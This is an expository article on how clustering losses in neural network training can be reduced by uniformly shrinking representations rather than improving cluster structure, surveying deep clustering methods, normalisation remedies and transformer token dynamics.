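# Lowering a clustering energy by changing scale instead of structure

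## What a clustering energy is and why changing scale can lower it

A clustering energy is a number that measures how tightly a set of points gathers into groups. Machine learning researchers use these energies to judge groupings and to train neural networks whose internal data should fall into groups. Many of them fall when all the points are scaled towards the origin by the same factor, even though this leaves the grouping unchanged. A network can therefore lower the energy during training just by scaling down its internal data.

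A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. At some layer it produces a list of numbers that stands for the photograph, called its representation. A list of ten numbers is also a point in ten-dimensional space, so a thousand photographs become a thousand points, some closer together than others.

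Training means searching for weights that make a chosen number, the loss, small. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient collects the slopes of the loss with respect to every weight and points in the direction of steepest increase, so the method repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) writes one step as θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ), where θ is the list of all weights, η is a small step size and ∇L is the gradient. This rule uses only the slopes of the loss, regardless of what the designer wanted the loss to express.

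### The k-means energy

The best-known clustering energy comes from k-means, a method that sorts points into k groups, each with a centre. For points h₁, …, hₙ and centres μ₁, …, μₖ the energy is

J = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖hᵢ − μⱼ‖²

J is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre, so a low J means tight groups. Its other names include inertia, within-cluster sum of squares and distortion (*The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, 2026). The word "energy" comes from physics, where systems settle into states of low energy. In *Hamiltonian formulations of centroid-based clustering*, Seong and Park (2025) take the analogy literally and write clustering as a search for the lowest-energy state of a quantum system.

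In ordinary statistics the data points are fixed, but their unit of measurement is arbitrary. Switching heights from metres to centimetres multiplies J by 10,000 and leaves the groups unchanged. Raymaekers and Zamar (2020), in *Pooled variable scaling for cluster analysis*, prove this for a single variable. Dividing all the data by s leaves the k-means groups unchanged and divides the objective by s. (Their objective is the square root of the average squared distance, hence s and not s squared.) The choice of unit does no harm when the data are fixed, because all candidate groupings are compared on the same points in the same unit. A network, however, produces its own points, so training can change their scale too.

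### What happens when everything shrinks

Multiply every point and every centre by the same positive constant s. Each squared distance becomes

‖s·hᵢ − s·μⱼ‖² = s²‖hᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Multiplying every point and centre by s multiplies all the squared distances by s², so each point stays assigned to the same centre. Adding up over the points gives J(s·h, s·μ) = s²J(h, μ). Shrinking everything to a tenth of its size therefore leaves one per cent of the energy. Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026) conclude in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* that a k-means term cannot be the only loss when the network also learns the representation.

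They also study a soft version of the energy, in which each point belongs partly to several centres and a constant called the bandwidth sets how sharply the nearest centre dominates. If the points and centres are scaled down together while the bandwidth stays fixed, the s² rule no longer applies exactly, but the soft energy still falls. It is lowest when all points and centres coincide.

It matters that the centres move too. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2020) explains why a network that pulls all its points towards a single centre must keep that centre fixed during training. If the centre were trainable, setting it and all the weights to zero would be a trivial optimum. This assumes layers without bias terms, the constants that a layer can add to its output. Fixing the centre removes that solution but not every useless one. If the first layer does have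 a bias term, setting that layer's weights to zero and its bias to the centre sends every input to the centre. This erases all distinctions between inputs without shrinking anything towards the origin. Seong and Park met a different trivial minimum. One version of their energy included the sizes of the two groups as multiplying factors, so it dropped to zero as soon as one group was empty, and they had to reweight it.

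Slightly smaller weights are enough to shrink a network's representation. In a network of L layers with ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones by zero) and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive factor s multiplies the output by s to the power L, because each layer contributes one factor of s. If the cluster centres scale with the output, the k-means energy is multiplied by s to the power 2L. In a three-layer network, making the weights ten per cent smaller therefore reduces the energy to 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of its original value.

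### The slope towards zero

Gradient descent will move along the shortcut only if the loss decreases in that direction, and a theorem of Euler's shows that it does.

A function F is homogeneous of degree k if F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for every positive α. The k-means energy is homogeneous of degree 2, with x standing for the coordinates of all points and centres together. Now differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to α and set α to 1. The left side gives the inner product of x with the gradient, the right side gives k times F(x), and so for the k-means energy

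⟨x, ∇J(x)⟩ = 2J(x)

A direct calculation confirms this. The gradient of J with respect to a point hᵢ is 2(hᵢ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the nearest centre, and the point contributes 2(μⱼ − hᵢ) to the gradient with respect to μⱼ. The inner product of the first with hᵢ plus the inner product of the second with μⱼ is 2‖hᵢ − μⱼ‖², which sums to 2J over all points.

x is the arrow from the origin to the current configuration, so −x is the direction in which everything shrinks at the same rate. The inner product of x with the gradient is positive unless every point already sits on its centre, so a step against the gradient has a component along −x. This argument doesn't cover the kinks in J, where a point is equally far from two centres and the ordinary gradient doesn't exist. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proves Euler's theorem for such functions, using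 a set of generalised slopes in place of the gradient.

The theorem also shows that if the points and centres can move freely and the steps are very small, the squared length of x changes at the rate −2⟨x, ∇J⟩, which is −4J. Under the k-means energy alone, the configuration therefore never grows, and it shrinks whenever J is positive. Euler's theorem does not by itself imply shrinking. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* applies it to classifiers that already label all their training examples correctly, whose weights grow without limit because larger outputs lower the classification loss.

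### Four points on a line

Suppose four points lie on a line at −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, with centres at −1 and 1. Every point is 0.1 from its centre, so each contributes 0.01 and the energy is 0.04.

There are at least two ways to lower this energy to 0.01. One is to halve every coordinate, which moves the points to −0.55, −0.45, 0.45 and 0.55 and the centres to −0.5 and 0.5. The other is to leave the centres where they are and tighten the groups, with points at −1.05, −0.95, 0.95 and 1.05. In both cases, each point contributes 0.0025. Halving every coordinate leaves the grouping unchanged, while tightening the groups makes each one half as wide and keeps them just as far apart.

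Each point belongs to the same group in all three configurations, so the assignments can't tell them apart. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers used here. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) contains proofs that the best k-means partition remains the best when the scale changes or when one group is pulled in towards its own centre.

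Comparing the energy with the overall spread does separate the two cases. The total squared spread is the sum of squared distances from all points to their common mean, which here is 0. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this total always equals a within-group part (the k-means energy, when each centre is the mean of its group) plus a between-group part that depends on how far the centres lie from the common mean. Dividing the within-group part by the total gives a number between 0 and 1, and a low value again means tight groups.

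| Configuration | Energy (within-group spread) | Total squared spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 4.04 | 0.0099 |
| Everything halved | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0099 |
| Groups tightened | 0.01 | 4.01 | 0.0025 |

Halving divides both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the ratio doesn't change. Tightening lowers the ratio because it divides the numerator by four but barely changes the denominator.

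The energy can also rise when the clustering improves. Multiplying the tightened configuration by 3 moves the points to −3.15, −2.85, 2.85 and 3.15 and raises the energy to 0.09. This is more than double the original value, although the groups are still twice as tight relative to their separation as they were at the start. If two networks produced the original and final configurations, comparing them by this energy alone would favor the one with the looser groups.

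### Scale, structure and invariance

Scale is the overall size of a set of points or weights, which changes when all of them are multiplied by one positive constant. Structure is the arrangement that stays the same under that multiplication. In the example's original configuration, the two points of a group are 0.2 apart and the centres are 2 apart, a ratio of one to ten. Halving keeps that ratio. Tightening makes it one to twenty, and so changes the structure.

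The definitions specify "one positive constant" because multiplying different coordinates by different constants stretches the space, which can change which points are close to which. Raymaekers and Zamar ran k-means on a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, each flower described by four measurements. They scored the resulting groups against the true species with the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 means perfect agreement. The unscaled measurements scored 0.73. Dividing each measurement by its own standard deviation, a routine step in data analysis, lowered the score to 0.62, while dividing instead by a scale they had designed for clustering raised it to 0.89. Both divisions change the structure, even though people often call them "scaling".

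A trivial transformation changes the measured number without changing the property that the number is supposed to measure. Whether a transformation is trivial therefore depends on what the measure is for. Halving the distances between the four points is trivial if the property of interest is how the points group relative to one another, but not if the actual distances matter.

A measure is invariant under a set of transformations if they do not change its value. The ratio in the table is invariant under changes of scale and under shifting all the points by the same amount, but not under stretching a single coordinate. A scale-invariant measure is homogeneous of degree 0, so by Euler's theorem the inner product of position and gradient is zero, and there is no longer a slope towards shrinking.

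### How much of a step is shrinkage

The gradient argument proves that shrinkage is always part of the step, but it doesn't determine how large a part. The four points show that the share can vary enormously.

Suppose first that gradient descent can move the four points and the two centres freely. The slopes at the points are −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, and the slopes at the centres are zero. (As a check on Euler's theorem, multiplying each slope by its point's position and adding gives 0.08, twice the energy.) A step against these slopes moves −1.1 and −0.9 towards −1, and 0.9 and 1.1 towards 1, which is the tightening the designer wanted. If descent continues until the energy reaches zero, the squared length of the whole configuration, centres included, falls only from 6.04 to 6.00, so the component along the direction of shrinking was always present but very small.

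Now suppose the network has a single adjustable weight w, which multiplies four fixed numbers, −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and the centres are always the group means. The energy is 0.04w² and its slope is 0.08w, so each gradient step with a step size of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.992. Starting from w = 1, after 87 steps the weight is below one half and the energy is below a quarter of its initial value. The ratio of within-group to total spread remains at 0.0099 throughout, because changing w only rescales the outputs, so the energy falls only because they shrink.

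Real networks fall between these extremes. They cannot place each point independently, because the same weights produce all the points, but they can do much more than rescale them. One would therefore expect a mixture, and *Generative One-Shot Face Recognition* (2019) describes one for a loss that pulls the representations of each person's photographs towards a centre for that person. Lowering this loss reduces the distances to the centres, but it also shortens the representations and the centres themselves. In the experiments, too much training with this loss made the representations too short and recognition worse than training without it.

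To the extent that an optimiser lowers the energy by shrinkage, it meets its objective as written but doesn't achieve the objective's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this *specification gaming*.

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, to do about it. Some rely on a second loss term to hold the scale, such as one that penalises a network when it cannot rebuild its inputs from their representations. Moradi Fard, Thonet and Gaussier (2018) use such a term in *Deep k-Means* and concluded from their experiments that shrinkage may not be important in practice. Others fix the scale before they measure anything, by giving every representation the same length or the whole set the same spread. A third group would leave the scale free and replace the energy with a measure that does not depend on it, such as the ratio of within-group to total spread. Some object to discarding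 scale, arguing that the size of a representation or of a set of weights can carry information.

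## First view: a second loss term is enough to hold the scale

Researchers who take the first view leave the clustering energy as it is and trust another part of the loss to hold the scale. Their usual setting is deep clustering, in which a network learns representations and groups them at the same time. An encoder f turns each input x into a representation z = f(x), and a decoder g tries to rebuild the input from it. Training minimises

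L = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(zᵢ)‖² + λ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖zᵢ − μⱼ‖²

The first sum is the reconstruction error, R. The second, C, is the k-means energy of the representations, so a low C means tight groups. The positive constant λ sets the weight on C.

The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. *An Introductory Survey to Autoencoder-based Deep Clustering* (2025) describes a common design, with encoder layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, a short final layer that often has one unit per cluster, and a decoder with the same layers in reverse. For pictures of the ten handwritten digits, such a decoder must rebuild 784 pixels from ten numbers. If the encoder sent every picture to the same point, the decoder could produce only one picture, and R would be large. The first view is based on this intuition, which is correct but incomplete.

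### From DEC to Deep k-Means

Deep Embedded Clustering (DEC), which much later work builds on, uses reconstruction only for pretraining. In *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*, Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015) first trained an autoencoder, then discarded the decoder and trained the encoder and the cluster centres on a clustering loss alone. Each point i has a share qᵢⱼ in each cluster j, proportional to 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²), where dᵢⱼ is its distance from the cluster's centre. DEC computes a more confident set of shares, pᵢⱼ, by squaring each qᵢⱼ, dividing by the cluster's total share and rescaling so that each point's shares sum to one. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the network trains towards a sharper version of its own assignments.

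DEC doesn't have the scale problem of k-means, or at least not in the same direction. The 1 in 1 + d² acts as a fixed unit of length. Multiplying each gradient by the position of its point or centre and adding up, as in the argument from Euler's theorem, gives the slope of the loss under uniform scaling:

2 Σᵢⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) dᵢⱼ² / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)

The fraction is smallest for the nearest centre, where p usually exceeds q, so the sum is usually negative. The loss therefore usually falls as the scale grows, as long as the targets p stay fixed.

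Yang, Fu and colleagues (2016) described a different problem with DEC in *Towards K-means-friendly Spaces*. Without a decoder, nothing ties the representation to the data, so a network can reach a low loss by sending arbitrary inputs to tight clusters. To show this, they generated 10,000 points in four groups and obscured the groups with a nonlinear map into 100 dimensions. DEC produced four separate clusters with arbitrary membership, and so did their own method without its reconstruction term.

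Their full method, the Deep Clustering Network (DCN), minimises the loss L given above, up to a factor of two in λ. It updates the network, the assignments and the centres in turn. On news stories from four topics, DCN scored 0.76 in normalised mutual information (NMI), while DEC scored 0.11. NMI runs from 0 for no agreement with the true labels to 1 for perfect agreement. The very unequal sizes of the topics may explain part of the gap, since DEC favours balanced clusters. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, DCN scored 0.81 and DEC scored 0.80. The DCN paper also contains the clearest statement of the first view, that the reconstruction term prevents all trivial solutions, including the all-zero representation.

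Guo, Gao and colleagues (2017) made the same repair to DEC itself in *Improved Deep Embedded Clustering with Local Structure Preservation*. Their version, IDEC, keeps the decoder and adds the reconstruction error to DEC's loss, with a weight of 0.1 on the clustering part. Accuracy on MNIST rose from 86.6 to 88.1 per cent, measured as the share of correctly labelled inputs under the best one-to-one matching of clusters to labels. By the end of training, IDEC had a higher clustering loss than DEC but better clusters.

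Deep k-Means (Moradi Fard et al., 2018) has the same two terms as DCN but replaces the hard choice of the nearest centre with a softmax. The softmax weights each centre in proportion to exp(−α × squared distance), where α is an inverse temperature. Because the softmax is smooth, gradient descent can train everything at once. In *An Approach Towards Learning K-means-friendly Deep Latent Representation*, Roy (2024) kept the two terms, changed the formula for the weights and ran ordinary k-means after each pass over the data to reset the centres.

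These methods are still in use. *Deep clustering with concrete k-means* (2019) relies on reconstruction to avoid degenerate solutions. *DeepNuParc* (2025) trains an autoencoder and k-means together to divide brain nuclei into small regions, with an extra rule for clusters that become nearly empty. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) even uses plain DEC to sort bursts of noise in a gravitational-wave detector.

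### Why reconstruction leaves the scale free

The autoencoder in Deep k-Means has a linear layer just before the representation, z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer before it. The decoder starts by computing Vz + c. Now choose a number s between 0 and 1 and make three changes:

1. Multiply W and b by s, so that every representation z becomes sz.
2. Multiply the cluster centres by s.
3. Divide V by s and leave c alone.

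The decoder's first layer now computes (V/s)(sz) + c, which is Vz + c, exactly as before. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the rebuilt inputs and R don't change at all. The clustering term becomes s²C. (A ReLU at the representation layer would make no difference, since it passes a positive factor straight through.)

Along this direction the loss is R + λs²C, where R does not change with s. If C is positive, the loss keeps falling as s gets smaller and approaches R without reaching it, because at s = 0 the decoder would receive nothing. So Yang and colleagues were right that reconstruction rules out the all-zero representation, but it still allows a representation a thousandth of the original size.

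The formula also depends on λ and s only through the product λs², so λ = 100 at a tenth of the scale is the same problem as λ = 1 at full scale. The value of λ therefore has no fixed meaning until something fixes the scale. In the DCN experiments on MNIST, clustering quality was insensitive to the exact value of λ. This insensitivity would be expected if the scale can change to offset a change in λ, but it could also occur in a method that is robust for a better reason.

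Researchers already knew the problem from linear models. In *Learning From Hidden Traits*, Yang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) approximated a table of data X by a product WH, in which the columns of H are the representations. Since (W/s)(sH) = WH, the product does not determine the size of H. They called this a scaling and counter-scaling ambiguity, warned that it can distort distances, and described a penalty on the squared sizes of W and H that balances the two. When the same three researchers moved to neural networks with DCN, they mentioned that the linear version had extra terms to stop H from going to zero, but they credited the reconstruction error with preventing trivial solutions and carried over only that safeguard.

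### The null result in Deep k-Means

In a short passage on what they call the "shrinking phenomenon", Moradi Fard and colleagues note that in both their own method and DCN, the clustering loss could become arbitrarily small without making the autoencoder's reconstructions any worse. They tried an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. They reasoned that a shrinking encoder needs a decoder with large weights, which the penalty discourages. They saw no difference between training with and without the penalty, so they left it out.

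There is a good case for their conclusion that shrinking may not matter in practice. If the shrinking is uniform and the decoder compensates, neither the rebuilt inputs nor the cluster assignments change, so someone who needs only those loses nothing directly. Clustering also starts from a pretrained autoencoder and runs for a limited time (100 passes over the data in their pretrained version), which gives the scale less opportunity to drift.

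The clustering term also did more than rescale. K-means run afresh on the learned representations recovered the true classes significantly better on most datasets than on those of a plain autoencoder. Rescaling alone could not have done that, so the arrangement of the points must have changed. Extra training is an unlikely explanation, because Guo and colleagues found that further training on reconstruction alone did not improve accuracy.

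But the null result is much weaker evidence than it looks. All the clustering scores in the paper (accuracy, NMI and the adjusted Rand index) compare assignments with true labels. Since k-means assignments don't depend on scale, shrinking a network's representation a thousandfold would leave these scores unchanged. The paper's t-SNE plots of the learned representations would also hide the shrinkage, because t-SNE adapts its unit of length to the spacing of the points. The paper reports neither the average length of a representation nor the clustering loss, either of which would have shown any shrinkage.

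The softmax is sensitive to scale, since α stays at 1,000 in the pretrained version while the distances shrink, but the effect is tiny at first. If the squared distance to the second-nearest centre is 1 greater than to the nearest, its weight relative to the nearest is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. After a tenfold cut in all squared distances, the relative weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is still effectively zero.

Shrinkage isn't entirely harmless either. The clustering term acts on the arrangement with weight λs², so it loses influence as the scale falls, and training drifts back towards that of a plain autoencoder. A soft energy with a fixed bandwidth fails more abruptly. Felix Arredondo and colleagues prove that once the squared bandwidth exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction, placing all centres at the common mean is a local minimum. In their deep clustering experiments, the learned representations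 contracted until their largest variance fell below the fixed squared bandwidth.

### How far an L2 penalty lets the scale fall

The L2 penalty does stop the scale from going to zero, and a short calculation gives the point where it stops. Let A be the sum of squared weights in the encoder's last layer, B the same sum for the decoder's first layer, and μ the strength of the penalty (without an index, so not a cluster centre). Rescaling by s multiplies A by s² and divides B by s². R doesn't change, so the part of the loss that depends on s is

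μ(s²A + B/s²) + λs²C

Differentiating with respect to s² and setting the result to zero gives μA − μB/s⁴ + λC = 0, and so

s⁴ = μB / (μA + λC)

Without a clustering term, the best scale s satisfies s⁴ = B/A, which makes the encoder and decoder weights equally large, as in the linear model. Adding a clustering term always makes the best scale smaller.

Take A = B = C = 1, so that the weights start out balanced, and λ = 0.1. For μ = 0.001, s⁴ is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.0099, and s² is about 0.0995. Scale alone has cut the clustering loss about tenfold, with the penalty switched on and no change in the arrangement of the points. Other strengths give:

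| Penalty strength μ | Clustering loss left at the best scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 0% |
| 0.0001 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 1 | 95% |

μ would have to be about 0.43, several times λ, to keep nine tenths of the clustering loss. A penalty that strong acts on every weight in the network and would probably damage the reconstruction.

The values of A, B and C are only illustrative, but two features of the real experiments make things worse. For MNIST, the search over λ in Deep k-Means selected λ = 1 for the pretrained version. Putting that into the formula with μ = 0.001 leaves 3 per cent of the clustering loss instead of 10. The network can also spread the rescaling over all its layers, which costs less than putting it all on one. With four layers on each side, each with squared weights summing to 1, and again λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, the best scale leaves only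 about 2 per cent. (This assumes that the penalty doesn't apply to the bias terms, which have to be rescaled too.)

An L2 penalty of ordinary strength is therefore a poor control for shrinkage. The scores with and without it would have matched whether both networks kept their scale or both shrank considerably.

### Clustering inside the reconstruction

Saha, Krotov and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Clustering with Associative Memories*, keep reconstruction but drop the separate clustering term. They object that R measures distances between inputs and C distances between representations, so the two are not comparable in size and λ is hard to choose. Their method, DCAM, puts the clustering between the encoder and the decoder. It uses an associative memory, a system that pulls any starting state towards one of several stored patterns. Here the patterns are the cluster centres ρ₁, …, ρₖ, and the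 energy of a representation v is

E(v) = −(1/2β) log Σⱼ exp(−β‖ρⱼ − v‖²)

Low energy means that v lies close to a centre, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the nearest centre dominates. Each representation takes T small steps downhill on this energy:

v ← v + τ Σⱼ wⱼ(ρⱼ − v)

The weights wⱼ are proportional to exp(−β‖ρⱼ − v‖²) and sum to one, and τ is the step size. Every point moves towards the centres near it. The decoder g rebuilds the input x from the moved point v′, and the only loss is the sum of ‖x − g(v′)‖² over all inputs.

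They relate this loss to the older one through the decoder's Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a distance. For each input,

‖x − g(v′)‖² ≤ 2‖x − g(z)‖² + 2K²‖z − v′‖²

The last term corresponds to the clustering loss, with K² in place of the older loss's constant λ. If the encoder, the centres and the moved points all shrink by a factor of s while the decoder expands by 1/s, the squared distance is multiplied by s² and K² is multiplied by 1/s². Their product does not change, so shrinking does not lower the bound.

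However, the loss differs from the bound, and scale can still affect the loss through β. If the points and centres become very small while β stays fixed, all the weights wⱼ approach 1/k, and a step becomes v ← (1 − τ)v + τρ̄, where ρ̄ is the mean of the centres. This moves every point the same fraction of the way towards ρ̄. For τ below 1, a decoder can undo this by scaling the points back up, so the network could in principle rebuild its inputs as well as an ordinary autoencoder does, without grouping any points.

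The results suggest that the trained networks did not lower the energy just by changing scale. The main score is the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1 and, unlike the k-means energy, is unaffected by uniform scaling. Among settings that kept the reconstruction error within 10 per cent of the pretrained autoencoder's, DCAM had the best silhouette on seven of eight datasets. It scored 0.970 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), where the best rival scored 0.923, and 0.891 against 0.552 on STL (photographs). The exception was USPS (postal digits), where DCAM scored 0.891 and the best rival 0.935.

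Saha and colleagues tuned every method for the silhouette, so these numbers reflect how compact the clusters are more than how correct they are. The results were less one-sided for agreement with true labels. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, DCAM reached an accuracy of 0.767 starting from features that another method had learned. Plain k-means on the same features reached 0.746, and the best rival reached 0.843.

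### Freezing the encoder

The simplest way to stop the clustering loss from shrinking the representation is not to train the encoder on it. Alfares, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Autoencoder Based Deep Clustering of Point Clouds* for three-dimensional shapes, represented as points on their surfaces. They train an autoencoder for reconstruction only, fix the encoder, and then run k-means on the 512 numbers it produces for each shape. They keep the clustering loss out of training because the encoder could reduce that loss trivially by mapping all inputs to nearly the same point. Once the encoder is fixed, the representations are fixed data, and multiplying them all by a constant would not change which clustering is best.

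On 4,899 shapes from ten categories, the best partition had eight clusters and an adjusted Rand index of 0.76. On 12,311 shapes from 40 categories, Alfares and colleagues settled on 30 clusters, and the index was 0.53. Most of the errors in the smaller set were confusions of desks with tables or night stands with dressers. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild shapes captures their coarse volume but smooths away thin parts, such as legs and drawers, that often distinguish one kind of furniture from another. The researchers conclude that this loss of detail limits any clustering of the frozen representations, whatever the number of clusters.

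Older experiments give a rough idea of how much freezing the encoder lowers accuracy. When Xie and colleagues froze the encoder in DEC, accuracy fell from 84.3 to 79.8 per cent on MNIST and from 75.6 to 69.6 per cent on a large collection of news stories. In the Deep k-Means experiments, k-means on a plain autoencoder's representations reached 80.8 per cent on MNIST, against 84.0 per cent for joint training. On a smaller sample of news stories the gap was 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

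## Second view: fix the scale before measuring

Freezing the encoder removes the shortcut, but the network can no longer learn from the clustering loss. The second view is to keep joint training but fix the scale of the vectors before computing the energy, either by dividing each vector by its length or by requiring the whole set to have a fixed total size. The network can still shrink its raw outputs, but this no longer changes the loss.

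### Oja's rule and Laplacian eigenmaps

The idea is older than deep learning. In the simplest version of Hebbian learning, a model of how connections in the brain strengthen with use, a neuron computes y = ⟨w, x⟩ from an input x and then adds ηyx to its weights w, where η is a small step size. The new squared length of the weights is

‖w + ηyx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2ηy² + η²y²‖x‖²

The weight vector w gets longer whenever y isn't zero, so it grows without limit. On average the rule increases the mean of y², and doubling w quadruples that mean. The k-means energy has the same flaw in reverse, since shrinking everything lowers it.

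In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja proposed dividing the new weights by their length after every step. If w starts with length 1 and η is small, the new length is about 1 + ηy², and the division gives approximately

w ← w + ηy(x − yw)

Averaged over the inputs, this rule changes the squared length of w at a rate proportional to 2(1 − ‖w‖²) times the mean of y², so the length moves towards 1. Once the length settles, learning only rotates w. If the inputs have zero mean, w turns towards the direction in which they vary most.

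Laplacian eigenmaps, which Mikhail Belkin and Partha Niyogi introduced in the early 2000s, use a constraint on the whole set of points. In one dimension, the method gives each data point a position yᵢ on a line and minimises the energy Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)², where Wᵢⱼ is the similarity between points i and j. The energy is low when similar points lie close together, but setting every yᵢ to zero would minimise it. Belkin and Niyogi rule this out by requiring Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ² = 1, where dᵢ is the total similarity of point i to the others. This fixes the scale but doesn't prevent collapse, because placing every point at the same nonzero position can satisfy the constraint and still give zero energy. They therefore also require Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ = 0.

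### Tokens as points on a sphere

The transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, is a more recent example. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and updates all the vectors layer by layer. In the attention step, each token takes in a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with the most weight on those that best match its own. Transformers also normalise the vectors, commonly by dividing each one by its length and then multiplying its coordinates by learned constants.

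Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, turned this into a problem in geometry. They set the learned constants to 1, so that every token stays on the unit sphere, and they treat depth in the network as time. (In one trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, the constants average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so they are at least nearly equal.) A token xᵢ then moves with velocity

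vᵢ = P[ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ / Zᵢ ]

Zᵢ, the sum of the exponentials, makes the weights add up to one, and β is an inverse temperature, as in DCAM. P removes the part of the arrow that points along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere. In this simplest version, the learned matrices of the attention step are all the identity, and every token attracts every other.

The interaction energy of n tokens is

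E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩)

A high E means that the tokens point the same way. The gradient of E with respect to xᵢ along the sphere is Zᵢvᵢ/n², so every token moves in the direction that increases E. E therefore changes at the rate Σᵢ Zᵢ‖vᵢ‖²/n², which is never negative.

Geshkovski and colleagues prove that the energy is highest when all tokens sit at one point and lowest when they cover the sphere uniformly, which a finite number of tokens can't do exactly. Finding the lowest energy for n points is related to sphere packing, and Geshkovski and colleagues note that many different arrangements can solve it, including the corners of certain regular solids. In their simulations of attracting tokens, a few clusters form quickly and then merge slowly until only one is left.

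On the sphere, the energy can fall only if the angles between the tokens change, so it works as a measure of clustering.

### What happens without the sphere

Suppose that the goal is to spread the tokens out, so training minimises the energy, but the tokens may now have any length. Write F for the average of exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) over all pairs, including each token paired with itself. Jensen's inequality states that the average of some exponentials is at least the exponential of their average exponent. The average of all the inner products is ‖m‖², where m is the mean of the tokens. So

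F ≥ exp(β‖m‖²) ≥ 1

Putting every token at the origin gives exactly 1, and no other arrangement does. The first inequality is an equality only if all the inner products are the same, and the second only if m = 0, which means the inner products average zero. Together these conditions make every inner product zero, including ⟨xᵢ, xᵢ⟩, the squared length of xᵢ, so every token must be at the origin. By this measure, tokens therefore count as most spread out when they are all at the same point.

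Shrinking the tokens also lowers F from every starting position other than the origin. When all tokens are multiplied by s, the derivative of F at s = 1 is 2β times the average of c·exp(βc), where c runs over the inner products. For every c, c·exp(βc) is at least c, with equality only at c = 0. The average is therefore at least ‖m‖², and it is positive unless all tokens are zero, so the tokens can come to rest only at the origin.

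Two tokens are enough to see how badly this distorts the measure. With β = 1, F takes these values:

| Arrangement | Length 1 | Length 0.5 | Length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 1.543 | 1.031 | 1.00005 |
| Same position | 2.718 | 1.284 | 1.010 |

At any fixed length, the opposite pair scores lower, as it should. But two tokens at the same position with length 0.5 score 1.284, which is lower than the 1.543 for an opposite pair with length 1.

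Gradient descent works worst when the tokens are clumped together, which is when spreading them would be most useful. If all tokens coincide, the gradient at each one points along the token itself, so a step shortens the tokens without separating them. When the tokens nearly coincide, the gradient still lies mostly along each token. On the sphere, the projection P removes this component, so any small separation between the tokens grows.

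The same four researchers had already proved a version of this result for moving tokens in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023). They left out normalisation and reversed the sign of attention, so that tokens repel. From any starting positions, every token ends up at the origin, and the sum of exp(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) never increases. The attention weights all approach 1/n, so attention no longer distinguishes between tokens. Each token's velocity is a positive factor times the negative gradient of that sum, so the theorem describes gradient descent with a separate, changing step size for each token. However, the theorem applies to tokens that move freely, whereas a network has to move them through shared weights.

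Attraction causes the opposite problem. Geshkovski and colleagues note that, without normalisation, most tokens diverge to infinity for most choices of the attention matrices. They had to rescale the tokens over time before any clusters became visible.

Details of the formula that make no difference on the sphere can reverse the shortcut off it. For unit vectors, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2⟨x, y⟩, so F equals a constant times the average of exp(−β‖x − y‖²/2). Off the sphere, shrinking all the tokens lowers the version with inner products but raises the version with distances, so minimising the distance version would make the tokens grow. Leaving out the pairs of a token with itself can have the same effect, even though those pairs only add a constant on the sphere. For example, with two opposite tokens of length r, the remaining term is exp(−βr²), which falls towards zero as r increases.

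### How scale returns through the weights

Normalising the tokens closes the shortcut only if no learned scale comes after the normalisation, and in a real transformer one does. Attention multiplies the tokens by two learned matrices, Q (for "query") and K (for "key"), before it takes inner products, and ⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩ equals ⟨xᵢ, Axⱼ⟩ with A = QᵀK. Geshkovski and colleagues use an energy of this form when they extend their analysis to certain matrices. With β set to 1 and constant factors left out, their energy is the average of exp(⟨xᵢ, Axⱼ⟩).

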